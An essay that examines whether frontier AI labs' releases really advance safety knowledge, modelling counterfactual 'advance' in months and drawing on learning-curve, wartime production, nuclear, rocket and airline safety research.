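# Does deploying frontier AI speed up safety progress, or would the same knowledge have arrived anyway?

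## What do AI labs claim that deployment teaches?

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), defend releasing them partly on grounds of safety. Users run into failures that the makers never thought to test for, and the makers then fix those failures and apply what they learned to the next system. How far this justifies a release depends on what would have happened without it. If another company would have run into the same failure two months later, the release brought that safety progress forward by two months, and that gain has to outweigh any harm the release caused.

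### Models, releases and safety knowledge

A frontier model is a model at or near the highest capability of its time. GPT-3, the text generator that OpenAI opened to outside developers in June 2020, was a frontier model then but is now far behind. Some laws define frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers duties under the European Union's AI Act, depends on legal thresholds of this kind, but the company's *Preparedness Framework*, its own policy on severe risks, does not.

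A lab can train a frontier model and test it in closed environments without deploying it. Training uses huge quantities of data to adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights. Deployment begins when people put the model to real use. It may be internal, where the lab's own staff use the model for their work, or limited to selected outsiders, such as developers in a private trial. It may also be general, meaning open to the public, often through a website or an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model on the lab's computers. A lab can also publish the weights, but it can't take them back afterward.

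OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sorts the company's safeguards roughly by stage: sealed-off computing environments during research, close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against misuse once outsiders get access. The *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold before deploying it. A model that reaches "Critical" is treated as dangerous even before deployment, so it needs safeguards during development, whatever the plans for release. Building a model and releasing it are separate decisions with separate risks, and a reason to build a model may not be a reason to release it.

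Safety knowledge helps prevent harm from AI. It consists of known failures, tests that detect them, and methods that reduce them. For example, OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that people used GPT-3 to write spam promotions for dubious medical products, which had not featured prominently in the company's first risk assessments. The company also built classifiers, programs that sort text by type, to detect content such as hate speech and harassment, and then used them to filter the training data for later models.

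It is not always clear what counts as safety research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, grew out of work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. It also made the models much easier to sell. Anthropic, in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), counted RLHF as safety research and acknowledged that people in the field dispute this.

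### The argument in the labs' own words

OpenAI's 2022 account of GPT-3 is an early and unusually concrete statement of the argument that labs learn from deployment. Before opening the API, the company worried most about influence operations (covert campaigns to sway public opinion), and it built much of its detection work around risks it had anticipated. Over the next two years it caught hundreds of actors trying to misuse the model for a much wider range of purposes, including roleplay of racist fantasies. It had capped the length of the model's outputs to make long misleading articles harder to produce, but a pilot study showed that the caps had little effect on policy violations. Academic benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) were also a poor guide, because some measured only occupational gender bias and others used multiple-choice questions when customers asked for free text.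 OpenAI called all this "insights we couldn't have gained without the experience of real-world deployment". It qualified this in a footnote, saying that it was not suggesting every developer should copy its approach and that some models benefit more than others from study before deployment.

Anthropic's argument a year later was of a different kind. Anthropic gave four reasons why safety research needs large, capable models:

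- The most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. Its examples were Constitutional AI, in which a model helps to train itself against written principles, and debate, in which models argue opposing sides for a judge.
- Researchers need to see how safety methods and properties change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, compelling evidence of the danger will have to come from large models.

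The company did not mention users in any of the four. It wrote that its evidence comes mostly from computational experiments, meaning training runs and evaluations. It came closest to arguing for real use when it remarked that a safety-minded organisation must know how to build the latest research into real systems quickly. It also warned that safety-motivated research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, and that excessive caution might leave careful researchers working on systems far behind the frontier.

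By 2025 OpenAI had turned its lessons into a general principle, iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in steps and learning from each. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* bases this principle on the view that AI progress is continuous. If progress came in one sudden jump, today's systems would be practice for that moment, and the right practice would be extreme caution. OpenAI now describes its handling of GPT-2 as an example of that approach. In 2019 it at first withheld the model over concerns about malicious uses, a decision people still dispute. If progress is continuous, each system resembles the next one closely enough to teach something about it, and then "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The company also reserved the right to restrict a risky model to trusted users or controlled settings in the future, or to release only the tools that the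 model had helped to make.

OpenAI has since applied the principle to a case with no public release. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model trained to work alone for long periods. During limited internal use, staff saw failures that the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's training and monitoring, and restored limited access. It concluded that the episode "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". Perhaps it did, but the lesson came from use by the company's own employees, not by the public.

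Two months later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a different main argument in *An Alien Mind* (2026). For Pachocki, the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is defence, because society will need powerful, aligned AI to secure its infrastructure against other AI. That argument would hold even if labs learned nothing from users. Pachocki did write that progress on alignment has been "very intertwined" with general AI progress, and gave RLHF and chain-of-thought monitoring as examples. Chain-of-thought monitoring means reading the written reasoning a model produces on its way to an answer, so it became possible only once labs had built models that reason in this way. But Pachocki also judged that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

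### Three claims that often travel together

These documents contain three claims. The access claim is that safety research needs frontier models to study. The user claim is that safety research needs people using those models for real purposes. The influence claim is that a careful lab at the frontier makes other labs more careful. In TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, combined the access and influence claims, saying that finding out what the dangers are requires building and studying powerful systems, and that Anthropic's way of competing can start a "race to the top" on safety. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* describes a similar pairing in the company's founding thesis, which holds that safety-minded labs have to be at the frontier because powerful AI is coming anyway, and that their competing on safety will lead rivals to improve theirs. Each claim may be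 true, but each needs different evidence.

The access claim has decent support, at least for some kinds of work. Anthropic pointed out that the API access customers get is not enough for interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), fine-tuning (further training) or reinforcement learning. Researchers need the model itself for this work. But that access does not depend on public release, and a researcher who already has the weights on the lab's own machines gains nothing for interpretability when the public starts using the model.

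Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei said the delay lasted roughly six months, because the company was unsure of the model's safety properties and unsure that it wanted to set off a race. When Anthropic explained why it had since begun to deploy Claude, it said that the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed. Anthropic was giving a reason to think release would do less harm, not reporting that its research had stalled for lack of users.

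Some readers doubted that the access claim supports even building the next model. In a forum thread on Anthropic's essay, one commenter granted for the sake of argument that alignment needs feedback from real neural networks, but concluded that labs should stop scaling and work out how new abilities emerged between GPT-3 and GPT-4 before making anything larger. Another thought that training the best models without releasing them would be a good policy, or would have been without the hype, since word of what a model can do leaks out and competitors learn what is possible. A third conceded that labs have a practical reason to release models, because frontier models are very expensive and releases help fund them. If a lab deploys for that reason, the safety benefit depends on what its researchers do with the money, and the lessons from users are a by-product.

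The claim about users rests on different evidence, including OpenAI's experience with GPT-3. OpenAI's employees would not have used the model to mass-produce promotions for dubious medicine. To learn what spammers want from a language model, a lab probably has to admit some people who might turn out to be spammers, or study them on someone else's system. By contrast, the July 2026 episode shows that staff doing ordinary work can bring out failures that come from the model's own conduct. OpenAI also learned many of its GPT-3 lessons while it was still choosing which developers to admit, since it started with a private trial and had only "recently" ended its waiting list when it published the lessons in March 2022. The record supports the claim that OpenAI learned from real users, but not the stronger claim that only general release could have taught it the same things.

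The influence claim is about how other companies behave, which a lab doesn't change just by learning from its own users. Anthropic lists "Ignite a race to the top on safety" as a company value in *Making AI systems you can rely on*. Amodei's main example is the responsible scaling policy, a commitment to stricter safeguards as models reach defined levels of risk. Anthropic was the first company to have one. The post *Don't rely on a race to the top* grants that competition produces some safety improvements, because customers complain when a model is unreliable and companies hurry to fix it. This pressure works best on faults that customers can see, and gives companies much less reason to fix faults that show up only in rare or high-stakes situations.

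The influence claim also needs its own counterfactual, an account of what would have happened had the lab not acted. A contributor to the forum discussion *Was releasing Claude 3 net negative* asked what OpenAI would have done if Anthropic had never existed, and guessed that OpenAI would not have invested more in safety or written its own version of a scaling policy. The contributor was less sure about the policy, because they believed the idea had started with ARC Evals, the testing group now named METR, which might have influenced OpenAI anyway. Influence can also speed up development. A commenter in the thread on Anthropic's essay suspected that ChatGPT exists partly because somebody at OpenAI heard how good the unreleased Claude was, though the commenter put only about 30% on this. Being near the front may make competitors read a lab's scaling policy, but nothing in the policy depends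 on what the lab learned from users. Anthropic's 2026 argument against pausing unilaterally relies on both influence and access, which is another reason to keep the claims separate.

### From "use reveals failures" to "deploy now"

To get from the experience with GPT-3 to a decision about the next release takes more steps than the labs usually write down. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly like this:

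1. Real use of a frontier model reveals failures.
2. Testing before deployment would have missed them.
3. The lab notices the failures and turns them into better tests and methods.
4. Those lessons carry over to later, more capable models and reach the people who build them.
5. *Others would not have learned the same thing on a similar timeline.*
6. A narrower deployment, to staff or selected outsiders, would not have taught it as well.
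7. The gain in safety outweighs the harm the deployment does, including any acceleration, meaning dangerous capabilities arriving earlier because of it.
8. So this lab should deploy now.

The labs' documents give the strongest support to the first three premises, where they describe things that happened. OpenAI itself is cautious about the fourth, calling insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive for future systems". The sixth looks doubtful for at least some lessons, given where OpenAI's lessons came from in 2020–22 and again in 2026.

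The value of a single lab's deployment depends on the fifth premise, in italics. If that premise is false, the world would have had nearly the same knowledge at nearly the same date without the deployment, even if the first four premises are true and the lab has an impressive record of incidents and fixes.

None of these documents argues for the fifth premise directly. When OpenAI wrote in 2022 that it could not have gained its insights without deployment, it was comparing deployment with relying on research alone, not with what other companies would have found. Yet the same post mentioned discussions with "other companies deploying language models", so by March 2022 others were already in a position to see some of the same misuse. The July 2026 account raises the same difficulty. It ends by predicting that the challenges "will not be unique to OpenAI", which OpenAI offered as a reason for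 sharing what it had learned. That is a good reason, but it also implies that other labs would eventually meet similar failures themselves. In that case, OpenAI contributed a head start, and the account does not estimate how long it was.

OpenAI's view that progress is continuous supports the fourth premise, since lessons carry over best between systems that differ by small steps, but it makes the fifth harder to defend. If several labs are making the same gradual progress, the lab just behind the leader will soon have a model with much the same faults, and users who will find them. The fifth premise is most plausible for a lab that is far ahead, that has failures peculiar to how it trains its models, or that watches its users more closely than any other lab does.

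The industry can need deployment to learn about safety problems even if any one company's release speeds up that learning by only a few weeks. A defender of deployment can object that if every lab held back because it expected another lab to find the problem, nobody would find it. That is right about all the labs together, but the conclusion here is about one lab holding back one release while others continue to deploy.

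## What does "it would have arrived anyway" mean, measured in months?

The claim that a safety lesson would have arrived anyway leaves out the date. The counterfactual advance is how much earlier a finding arrives because a given lab deployed than it would have arrived from others. The fifth premise of the labs' argument, that others would not have learned the same thing on a similar timeline, amounts to a claim that this advance is long.

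*Superintelligence 29*, a reading-group post on the last chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarises his idea that a discovery makes information arrive earlier than it otherwise would have. An early answer is worth little for many questions in mathematics and philosophy, but it can be worth a lot for AI safety, because people may need the answer by a certain date.

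### Being first and being necessary

Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently at roughly the same time. Sempere (2019) concludes in *Shapley values* that each had a counterfactual impact of zero, since either would have invented it without the other. Measured in time, the first inventor's impact is small but not zero, and equals how long the world would have waited for the other.

Parfit (1984) explains in *Reasons and Persons* why being first can matter so little. Suppose you can save either J's life or K's arm, and you know that someone else will save J if you don't. Parfit thinks you should save K's arm, because J will live either way. A lab that finds a failure just before its rivals would have is in much the same position as someone who saves J.

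Writers on career choice call this replaceability. MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, imagines a charity worker, Sophie, who saves ten lives a week. If her replacement would have saved nine, Sophie saves only one extra life a week. In this example the replacement starts at once and does the job slightly worse. With a safety finding, the loss is mostly time, because a rival would discover much the same fact months later.

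80,000 Hours, which had promoted the idea, later warned against relying on it. Its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) points out that replaceability shows that someone's true impact is smaller than it looks, but not how much smaller, so the impact may still be large. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, criticised the simple comparison between a person and their replacement because a chain of further replacements follows. Something similar happens among labs. A rival that reads about one failure can spend its time looking for another, so an early finding may bring later ones forward too. But the staff of a lab that held back would also have done something else with their time, perhaps other safety work.

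### A constant rate of rediscovery

The simplest model ignores these knock-on effects. Suppose a lab has just made a finding and everyone has learned of it. Let $r$ be the rediscovery rate, the chance per year that someone else would have made the finding independently. In a very short stretch of time $dt$, the chance that nobody makes it is $1 - r\,dt$. Multiplying these chances together over $T$ years gives the chance that nobody makes it in all that time:

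$$P(\text{nobody within } T) = e^{-rT}$$

Each further day counts towards the advance only if nobody else would have made the finding by then. Adding up the chance of this over all future days gives the expected advance:

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-rt}\,dt = \frac{1}{r}$$

Often only the next $T$ years matter, perhaps because nobody will be using that kind of model afterwards. Waiting beyond $T$ then adds nothing, and the expected advance is

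$$\int_0^T e^{-rt}\,dt = \frac{1 - e^{-rT}}{r}$$

If several groups search independently, $r$ is the sum of their rates of success. Strictly, if the lab would have kept searching without deploying, $r$ should also include its rate of success from its own tests.

If three other labs could each find the same failure in a year on average, each has a rate of 1 per year, so $r$ is 3 and the expected advance is a third of a year, or 4 months. Individual cases vary widely around this average. Half the time, another lab would have made the finding within about 12 weeks, but there is a 5% chance that none would have made it within a year. Parfit considers it a mistake in moral reasoning to ignore small chances of large effects, and the average includes them.

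For an obscure failure with an $r$ of 0.1, where only the next two years matter, the expected advance is $(1 - e^{-0.2})/0.1$, which is about 1.8 years or 22 months. Without the time limit, it would be ten years. There is an 82% chance that nobody else would have made the finding in those two years.

When $r$ is 3, doubling it halves the advance, and limiting the window to two years makes almost no difference. When $r$ is 0.1, the advance depends mainly on the length of the window. Halving $r$ only raises the advance from 22 months to 23, so an evaluator can be badly wrong about the rate and still get nearly the right answer.

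People who argue about whether something was coming anyway are often arguing about $r$ without giving a number. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of RLHF, wrote that it was becoming "increasingly overdetermined that people would have done it". Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) replied that few researchers worked at the cutting edge and that what seems obvious to one person isn't obvious to everyone. If others would have taken another year to develop RLHF, both had a point, because it was coming anyway and a year can matter.

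### Where a constant rate misleads

The 4-month figure depends on the three rivals searching independently. Suppose instead that all three would have learned of the failure from the same outside event, such as a university group's paper, and that this event was a year away on average. Then there is only one search, and the expected advance is a year.

The most important shared event is probably the arrival of a comparable model. If a failure appears only at a certain level of capability, no rival can find it before reaching that level. Let $L$ be the time until the rivals have such a model. The expected advance, with no time limit, becomes

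$$L + \frac{1}{r}$$

The wait for rivals to catch up may be short. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) placed many models on a common capability scale and found the top ten within about 0.2 units of each other, while the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year. At that rate, closing the gap takes a little over 4 months. If three rivals first close it and then need a year each on average, the advance is about 8 months, twice what the simple model gives. The gap may also depend more on the followers than on the leader. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) found that developers improve more in the capabilities where they lag, but found no evidence that a stronger rival predicts a stronger next model. The analysis was observational and could not identify the mechanism.

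Historical evidence counts against the idea that researchers search independently at one common rate. Such searches would make the number of independent discoverers per discovery follow a Poisson distribution, which the sociologist Robert Merton used to model multiple discoveries. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) found a long tail instead, with a few discoveries having far more independent discoverers than Merton's model predicts. Their main test is loose, since it treats papers as versions of the same discovery when they displace the same earlier work. But the tail also appeared in three datasets that other researchers, including Merton, had compiled in other ways.

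If rates vary this much, using an average rate gives the wrong answer. Suppose half of a lab's findings have an $r$ of 3 and half have an $r$ of 0.1, again with a two-year limit. Their advances are 4 and 22 months, which average 13 months. Averaging the rates first would give an $r$ of 1.55 and an advance of only about 7 months. A lab's contribution may therefore come mostly from the minority of its findings that hardly anyone else was going to make, and a list of its best-known discoveries may be a poor guide to that contribution.

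Rates also change over time. Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that a missed discovery may become easier as people fill in the knowledge around it, or less likely as the field moves on. For AI failures, the rate seems more likely to rise while rivals are gaining users. If $r$ is 0.5 in the first year and 3 after that, the expected advance is about 12 months, whereas extrapolating from the first year alone would give 24. A constant rate also implies that rivals who have searched for a year are no closer to the discovery than rivals who started yesterday, which is hard to believe of a team halfway through building the right test.

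The hardest problem is that nobody can observe the counterfactual. Clancy notes that once somebody has made a discovery, the people most capable of making it independently tend to hear about it and stop looking. So if nobody else has found a failure that a lab reports, that is weak evidence that nobody would have. Reports of the same failure from other labs are ambiguous too, because those labs may have looked only after reading the first announcement. Clear evidence comes mainly from cases where two groups made the same finding before either could have heard of the other's, so estimates of $r$ have to rely on such cases or on similar findings in other fields.

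### One lab holding back, or all of them

The answer can be very different if no lab deploys than if only one holds back. Suppose, for example, that four labs are deciding whether to deploy similar models. Each lab that deploys would find a certain failure at a rate of 1 per year, while researchers working without any deployment would find it at a rate of 0.1 per year. Only the next two years matter.

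| Labs that deploy | Expected wait for the finding | Time saved by adding the last lab |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.8 months | |
| One | 9.7 months | 12.1 months |
| Two | 5.6 months | 4.1 months |
| Three | 3.9 months | 1.8 months |
| Four | 2.9 months | 0.9 months |

If all four labs deploy, together they bring the finding forward by about 19 months. If any one of them had held back, the finding would have arrived only about one month later. The four single-lab contributions add up to less than 4 months, so their sum leaves out most of the joint benefit.

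The 4 months in the earlier example apply to a lab that has already made the finding. A lab still deciding whether to deploy has only about a one-in-four chance of being the first to find the failure, so its expected advance is a quarter of 4 months, or one month. A lab that judges its next release by the advances on its past findings will overestimate what it is likely to learn from the release.

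The single-lab figure also depends on how the other labs would have responded. If the absent lab's customers all moved to its rivals, the same number of people would run into failures, and the lab's contribution could fall close to zero. If two other labs held back in response, the expected wait would rise to almost 10 months.

Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when it would still have happened if any one of the people who caused it had acted differently. In one of Parfit's cases, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither person makes a difference to whether he dies, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody did anything wrong. In a benign case, five people together save a hundred miners by standing on a platform to raise a lift, although four would have been enough and so none of the five individually makes a difference.

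One response is to divide the credit using the Shapley value, which Sempere recommends. This rule from game theory averages each participant's contribution over all the orders in which they could have joined. It gives Newton and Leibniz half of the credit each, and would give each of the four labs about 4.7 months. Sempere argues that people who each maximise their own counterfactual impact can end up with a worse result overall. For example, two donors might jointly fund one project worth 15 units, because each counts all 15 as their own impact, when they could have funded two separate projects worth 10 each, or 20 in total.

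Shared credit can be a very bad guide to a single decision, though. In another of Parfit's examples, four people can already save the hundred miners, and a fifth could either join them or save ten other people alone. By joining, the fifth person would get credit for twenty lives, but the ten others would die needlessly. Similarly, a lab that credits itself with 4.7 months may accept harms from its release that a gain of one month would not justify. Sempere's donors have a real problem, but they can also solve it by asking what the two of them could do together.

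In 1984 Parfit held that an act that makes no difference can still be wrong, or be what someone ought to do, because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm or benefit people. He withdrew this in the draft *What We Together Do* (Parfit 1988), arguing that the two killers act wrongly together but that, blame and intention aside, neither act is wrong on its own. The draft also describes cases between the extremes, where each extra act has some effect but the effect shrinks as more people act. The four labs are closer to these cases than to the shooting, since the fourth deployment still saves a month.

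The right comparison depends on who is deciding. A lab considering its next release while its rivals carry on should count something like the one month, and a government considering a rule for every lab should count something like the 19. So a lab can't cite the industry's 19 months as a reason for its own release, and a critic can't infer from the lab's one month that the industry would learn almost as much with no deployment at all.

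Together, the labs could also get most of the benefit while some of them held back, if they shared what they learned. In the example, a single deployment provides about 12 of the 19 months, and two provide about 16. But each lab would have to know that the others would keep to the arrangement, and they would have to agree on which of them got to deploy.

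## Do industries become safer by operating, or simply as time passes?

Factories, power stations, airlines and rocket programmes have counted their output and their failures for decades, and most of them improved over that time. This gives some support to labs that defend deployment as a way to learn. But deployment can speed up only the improvement that comes from operating, and in most industries operating experience has grown so steadily that its effect is hard to separate from that of time passing.

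### The learning curve

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of building a given model of aeroplane in a given plant falls as a power of the number the plant has built. If $Y$ is cumulative output and $b$ is a positive constant, the cost of one more unit is

$$C = C_0\,Y^{-b}$$

Economists call this relation a learning curve, an experience curve or Wright's law. Each doubling of $Y$ multiplies the cost by $2^{-b}$, which cuts it by a constant fraction, $1 - 2^{-b}$, called the learning rate. Wright's aeroplanes had a learning rate of about 20%, so $b$ was about 0.32. At that rate, if the first plane took 100,000 hours of work, the second would take 80,000 and the fourth 64,000. Each doubling requires twice as many additional planes as the one before, so the first takes one more plane and the tenth takes 512.

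Clancy's *How useful are learning curves, really?* describes a model by Auerswald, Kauffman, Lobo and Shell that helps explain the shape of learning curves. A production process has 100 steps, some of which work better than others. Workers change a step at random and keep the change if the whole process improves. At first, about half of all changes help. Later, fewer do, because most steps already work well and a change that improves one step often worsens others that depend on it. When steps interact this way, costs fall along something close to a learning curve, even though the factory makes the same amount every year.

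Kenneth Arrow's 1962 theory of learning by doing extended the idea to whole economies. In this theory, production resembles an investment because making each unit adds experience that lowers the cost of later ones. Governments have subsidised young industries on this reasoning, hoping that experience would lower their costs until they could compete. The labs make a similar argument for deployment, except that they expect experience to reduce failures rather than costs.

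### How a steady trend passes for learning

Nordhaus (2009), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, showed how badly this reasoning can go wrong when costs also fall for other reasons, such as research, economies of scale or inventions from outside the industry. Suppose these other causes lower costs at a steady rate $h$ per year, on top of any learning:

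$$C_t = C_0\,e^{-ht}\,Y_t^{-b}$$

If yearly output has long grown at a steady rate $g$, cumulative output grows at the same rate, so $\ln Y_t = \ln Y_0 + gt$. Taking the logarithm of the cost, and replacing $t$ with $(\ln Y_t - \ln Y_0)/g$, gives

$$\ln C_t = \text{constant} - \left(b + \frac{h}{g}\right)\ln Y_t$$

On a graph of log cost against log output, this is a straight line. An analyst who fits a learning curve to it will get an exponent of $b + h/g$ and mistake it for $b$. More years of the same steady growth won't help separate the effects of experience and time, because the two will keep increasing together.

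If the true $b$ is 0.16, other causes lower costs by 5% a year, and output grows by 25% a year, then $h/g$ is 0.2 and the fitted exponent is 0.36. The apparent learning rate is about 22% per doubling of cumulative output, but the true rate is about 10%. Costs fall by 9% a year, and 5 of those 9 points would have come without any production. A government that paid to double cumulative output immediately, expecting a 22% saving, would save less than half that.

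Causation can also run the other way, with lower costs increasing production. Clancy imagines a solar industry in which costs fall by 20% every two years regardless of how much is produced, and each fall in price doubles demand. Cumulative output then doubles every two years as well, so the industry seems to have a learning rate of 20% even though production does nothing to lower costs. Nordhaus includes this feedback in his model. In one of his examples, unrelated progress lowers costs by 1% a year, demand grows by 4% a year on its own, and a 1% fall in price raises demand by 1%. The fitted learning exponent is 0.2, although the true one is zero.

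As the algebra suggests, real data do little to separate the effect of experience from the effect of time. Nordhaus estimated learning exponents for 34 American industries, and when he ignored other kinds of progress, only 4 fell between 0 and 0.5, the range he considered plausible. When he added a time trend, the new estimates were almost uncorrelated with the old ones (the correlation was 0.009). Clancy describes another study that forecast the costs of 51 products and technologies, once from experience and once from time alone. The two forecasts did about equally well in most cases.

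Whether experience or the passage of time explains the improvement matters a lot to someone deciding how much to produce, though hardly at all to someone who only wants a forecast. Nordhaus calculated that, with a learning exponent of 0.2 and a discount rate of 5%, a planner who credits production with savings that came from elsewhere would underestimate the full cost of one more unit by 39% to 51%. A lab that credits its releases with all the safety progress that occurred over the same period is making this mistake too, and will accept more harm from the next release than what it learns from that release justifies.

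### What the war pulled apart

Experience can be separated from time only when production stops growing steadily. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) studies such a case, American military production during the Second World War. Orders depended mostly on military need rather than price, and they surged, levelled off and then fell. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and cut production sharply by the following spring. The labour needed per car kept falling more or less continuously, even while production dropped.

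Lafond and colleagues assembled three sets of data. The first had 152 monthly series on hours of labour per unit, mostly for aircraft, with some ships and motor vehicles. The second had an early and a late unit cost for each of 523 military products, partly from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald located in the National Archives. The third had price indices for contracts at branches of the War Department. They then estimated how far costs fell with experience and how far they fell with each passing month regardless of experience. Converted from exponents into learning rates, the results are:

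| Data | Learning rate, ignoring time | Learning rate, allowing for time | Share of the fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit cost of products | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 12% | 7% | 54% |

Lafond and colleagues concluded that experience and time contributed roughly equally. The labour results held up in most of their checks, but the effect of experience on contract prices disappeared once they allowed each branch its own time trend. Products also varied widely in how much they benefited from experience. "Experience" includes anything that grew along with production of a particular item, including research on how to make it, so the half attributed to experience isn't all learning on the factory floor.

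Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, questions whether wartime orders were independent of productivity, since the military sent them to the plants it expected to deliver fastest. Ilzetzki therefore used national demand for broad types of aircraft, such as bombers or fighters, which depended on strategy. Each extra 1% of demand raised an average plant's productivity by about a third of a percent. The gains over the following year were 60% to 100% larger in plants that had been running close to capacity at the start of the war. Under that pressure, managers replaced nearly handmade production with production lines, sent work to subcontractors and tried to reduce absenteeism. Since plants with slack gained much less from the same extra demand, experience alone can't explain all the gains.

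Organisations also forget, and if old experience counts for less each month, a plant has to keep producing just to maintain its stock of it. Lafond and colleagues tested this by giving older output less weight in their calculations, which tended to slightly raise the share of the savings due to time. In an earlier study of the Boeing plant that built B-17 bombers, Mishina found that productivity stopped growing when production slowed, but that pattern didn't hold across the larger wartime dataset.

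The biggest obstacle to applying these results elsewhere is that wartime factories mostly mass-produced fixed designs. Lafond and colleagues point out that many of today's experience curves span successive designs, and the wartime estimates are much less informative about those.

### From costs to accidents

Defect rates are a closer comparison for safety than costs are. Clancy recounts a study by Levitt, List and Syverson of a car plant in its first year after a major redesign. The defect rate fell quickly at first and then more slowly. Plotted against cumulative production on logarithmic scales, the decline was a straight line. When two parts kept failing to fit together, for example, workers traced the problem to one moulded part whose shape varied, and the plant fixed it by adjusting the plastic. A second shift started midway through the year, after only a week of training, and matched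 the first shift's defect rate on its first full day, so much of what the plant had learned must have been in its procedures rather than in the skills of individual workers.

The plant's technology hardly changed during the year, so this is fairly good evidence of learning from operation. But when Levitt and colleagues used weekly figures, the estimated effects of time and experience had opposite signs. They needed daily figures to avoid this problem.

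A car plant can learn this way because it has many minor defects to learn from, but nuclear operators can't learn from repeated meltdowns. In March 1979, the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) examined what happened to American plants afterwards. It followed 47 plants through 5,349 periods of continuous operation between 1976 and 1991, and estimated the risk that a running plant would have an unplanned outage. More than 70% of these outages began with a scram, a rapid shutdown that puts heavy stress on the equipment and raises the risk of a serious accident. The statistical model allowed for how recently each plant had refuelled and how long its last outage had been, since both affect the risk of another outage.

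The average risk was 20% lower in 1980–85 than before the accident, and 49% lower in 1986–91. The plants improved faster as they entered their second decade, whereas on an ordinary learning curve they would have improved quickly at first and then more slowly.

The response to the accident fits the timing much better. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, stepped up inspections and pushed for better training and control-room redesigns. The power companies created an institute to evaluate one another's plants and share what each had learned. The industry had 12 full-scale control-room simulators in 1979 and 71 by 1988. These programmes took years to complete, so most of their effect should have come late, as it did.

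The improvement was also concentrated at the plants regulators had most reason to push. Of the 15 plants with the highest risk before the accident, 12 improved by a statistically significant amount, compared with 3 of the 15 safest. Earlier bad luck might account for some of this, because plants with unusually poor records tend to move back toward the average anyway. But plants with unusually good records should then have become worse, and David and colleagues found those records remarkably stable.

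The reforms applied to all American plants, so these 47 have no comparison group, and David and colleagues don't claim to know how much of the improvement the reforms caused. The accident was unexpected, which does help. Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, treat it as a natural experiment because it led to a sudden and permanent tightening of safety regulation.

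Before the meltdown at Three Mile Island, the plant's other reactor had the lowest outage risk of all 47 reactors. It had the same valve flaw that played a major part in the meltdown, but the flaw had not led to a high rate of outages, so years of smooth operation had not warned its owners about it.

### Learning from failures

Three Mile Island suggests that an industry can operate for years without learning much, and then learn a lot from one failure. In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Madsen and Desai tested something close to this on rockets by comparing how much an organisation's past successes and past failures improved its later launches. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, the study covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Organisations that had failed before were less likely to fail later, but they learned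 little from success. After a year, they had kept 89% of what they learned from failures but only 34% of what they learned from successes. At those rates, an organisation launching at a steady pace would retain about nine years' worth of lessons from failure, but only a year and a half's worth from success.

University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) gives Desai's example of two space shuttle flights. A piece of insulation broke off during a launch of Atlantis and damaged a booster, but the mission succeeded and little investigation followed. Insulation broke off again when Columbia launched, and this time the shuttle was destroyed and its seven crew members died. Investigators then recommended 29 changes. NASA could have learned much of this from Atlantis, without losing a crew, if it had treated the damage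 as a failure.

The statistical result is less secure than the example. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* shows that the usual test for such learning finds it even in random data. The test predicts the next outcome from the numbers of past successes and failures. Between failures, the count of failures stays the same while the count of successes rises, and every such run ends in a failure. Failure therefore appears to become more likely as successes accumulate. To lower the predicted risk again after each failure, the test must then give past failures a protective effect.

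*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* also tried the usual method on American liver transplants. The method showed strong learning from failure in the real records, but about twice as much in simulated records where deaths occurred at random. A better test was whether a patient's death within a day of surgery changed the next patient's chances at the same centre. Across more than 111,000 transplants, the next patient's risk of dying within a day was, if anything, higher after such a death. The paper lists the rocket study among those that used a similar method. The rocket study's other controls may have reduced the problem, so this doesn't refute it, but the contrast between 89% and 34% is weak evidence.

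*Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) provides another test, using accidents and lesser incidents at American airlines from 1983 to 1997. Specialist airlines, which have simpler operations, had fewer accidents later if their earlier ones had varied causes. Generalist airlines benefited more from other airlines' experience and from general improvements in technology. One executive described two accidents at the same airline within a year. In one, a pilot took off without de-icing the plane. In the other, maintenance workers forgot to replace engine covers, and the engines lost their oil in flight. The accidents looked unrelated until the airline realised that everyone involved had been hurrying to get planes out on time.

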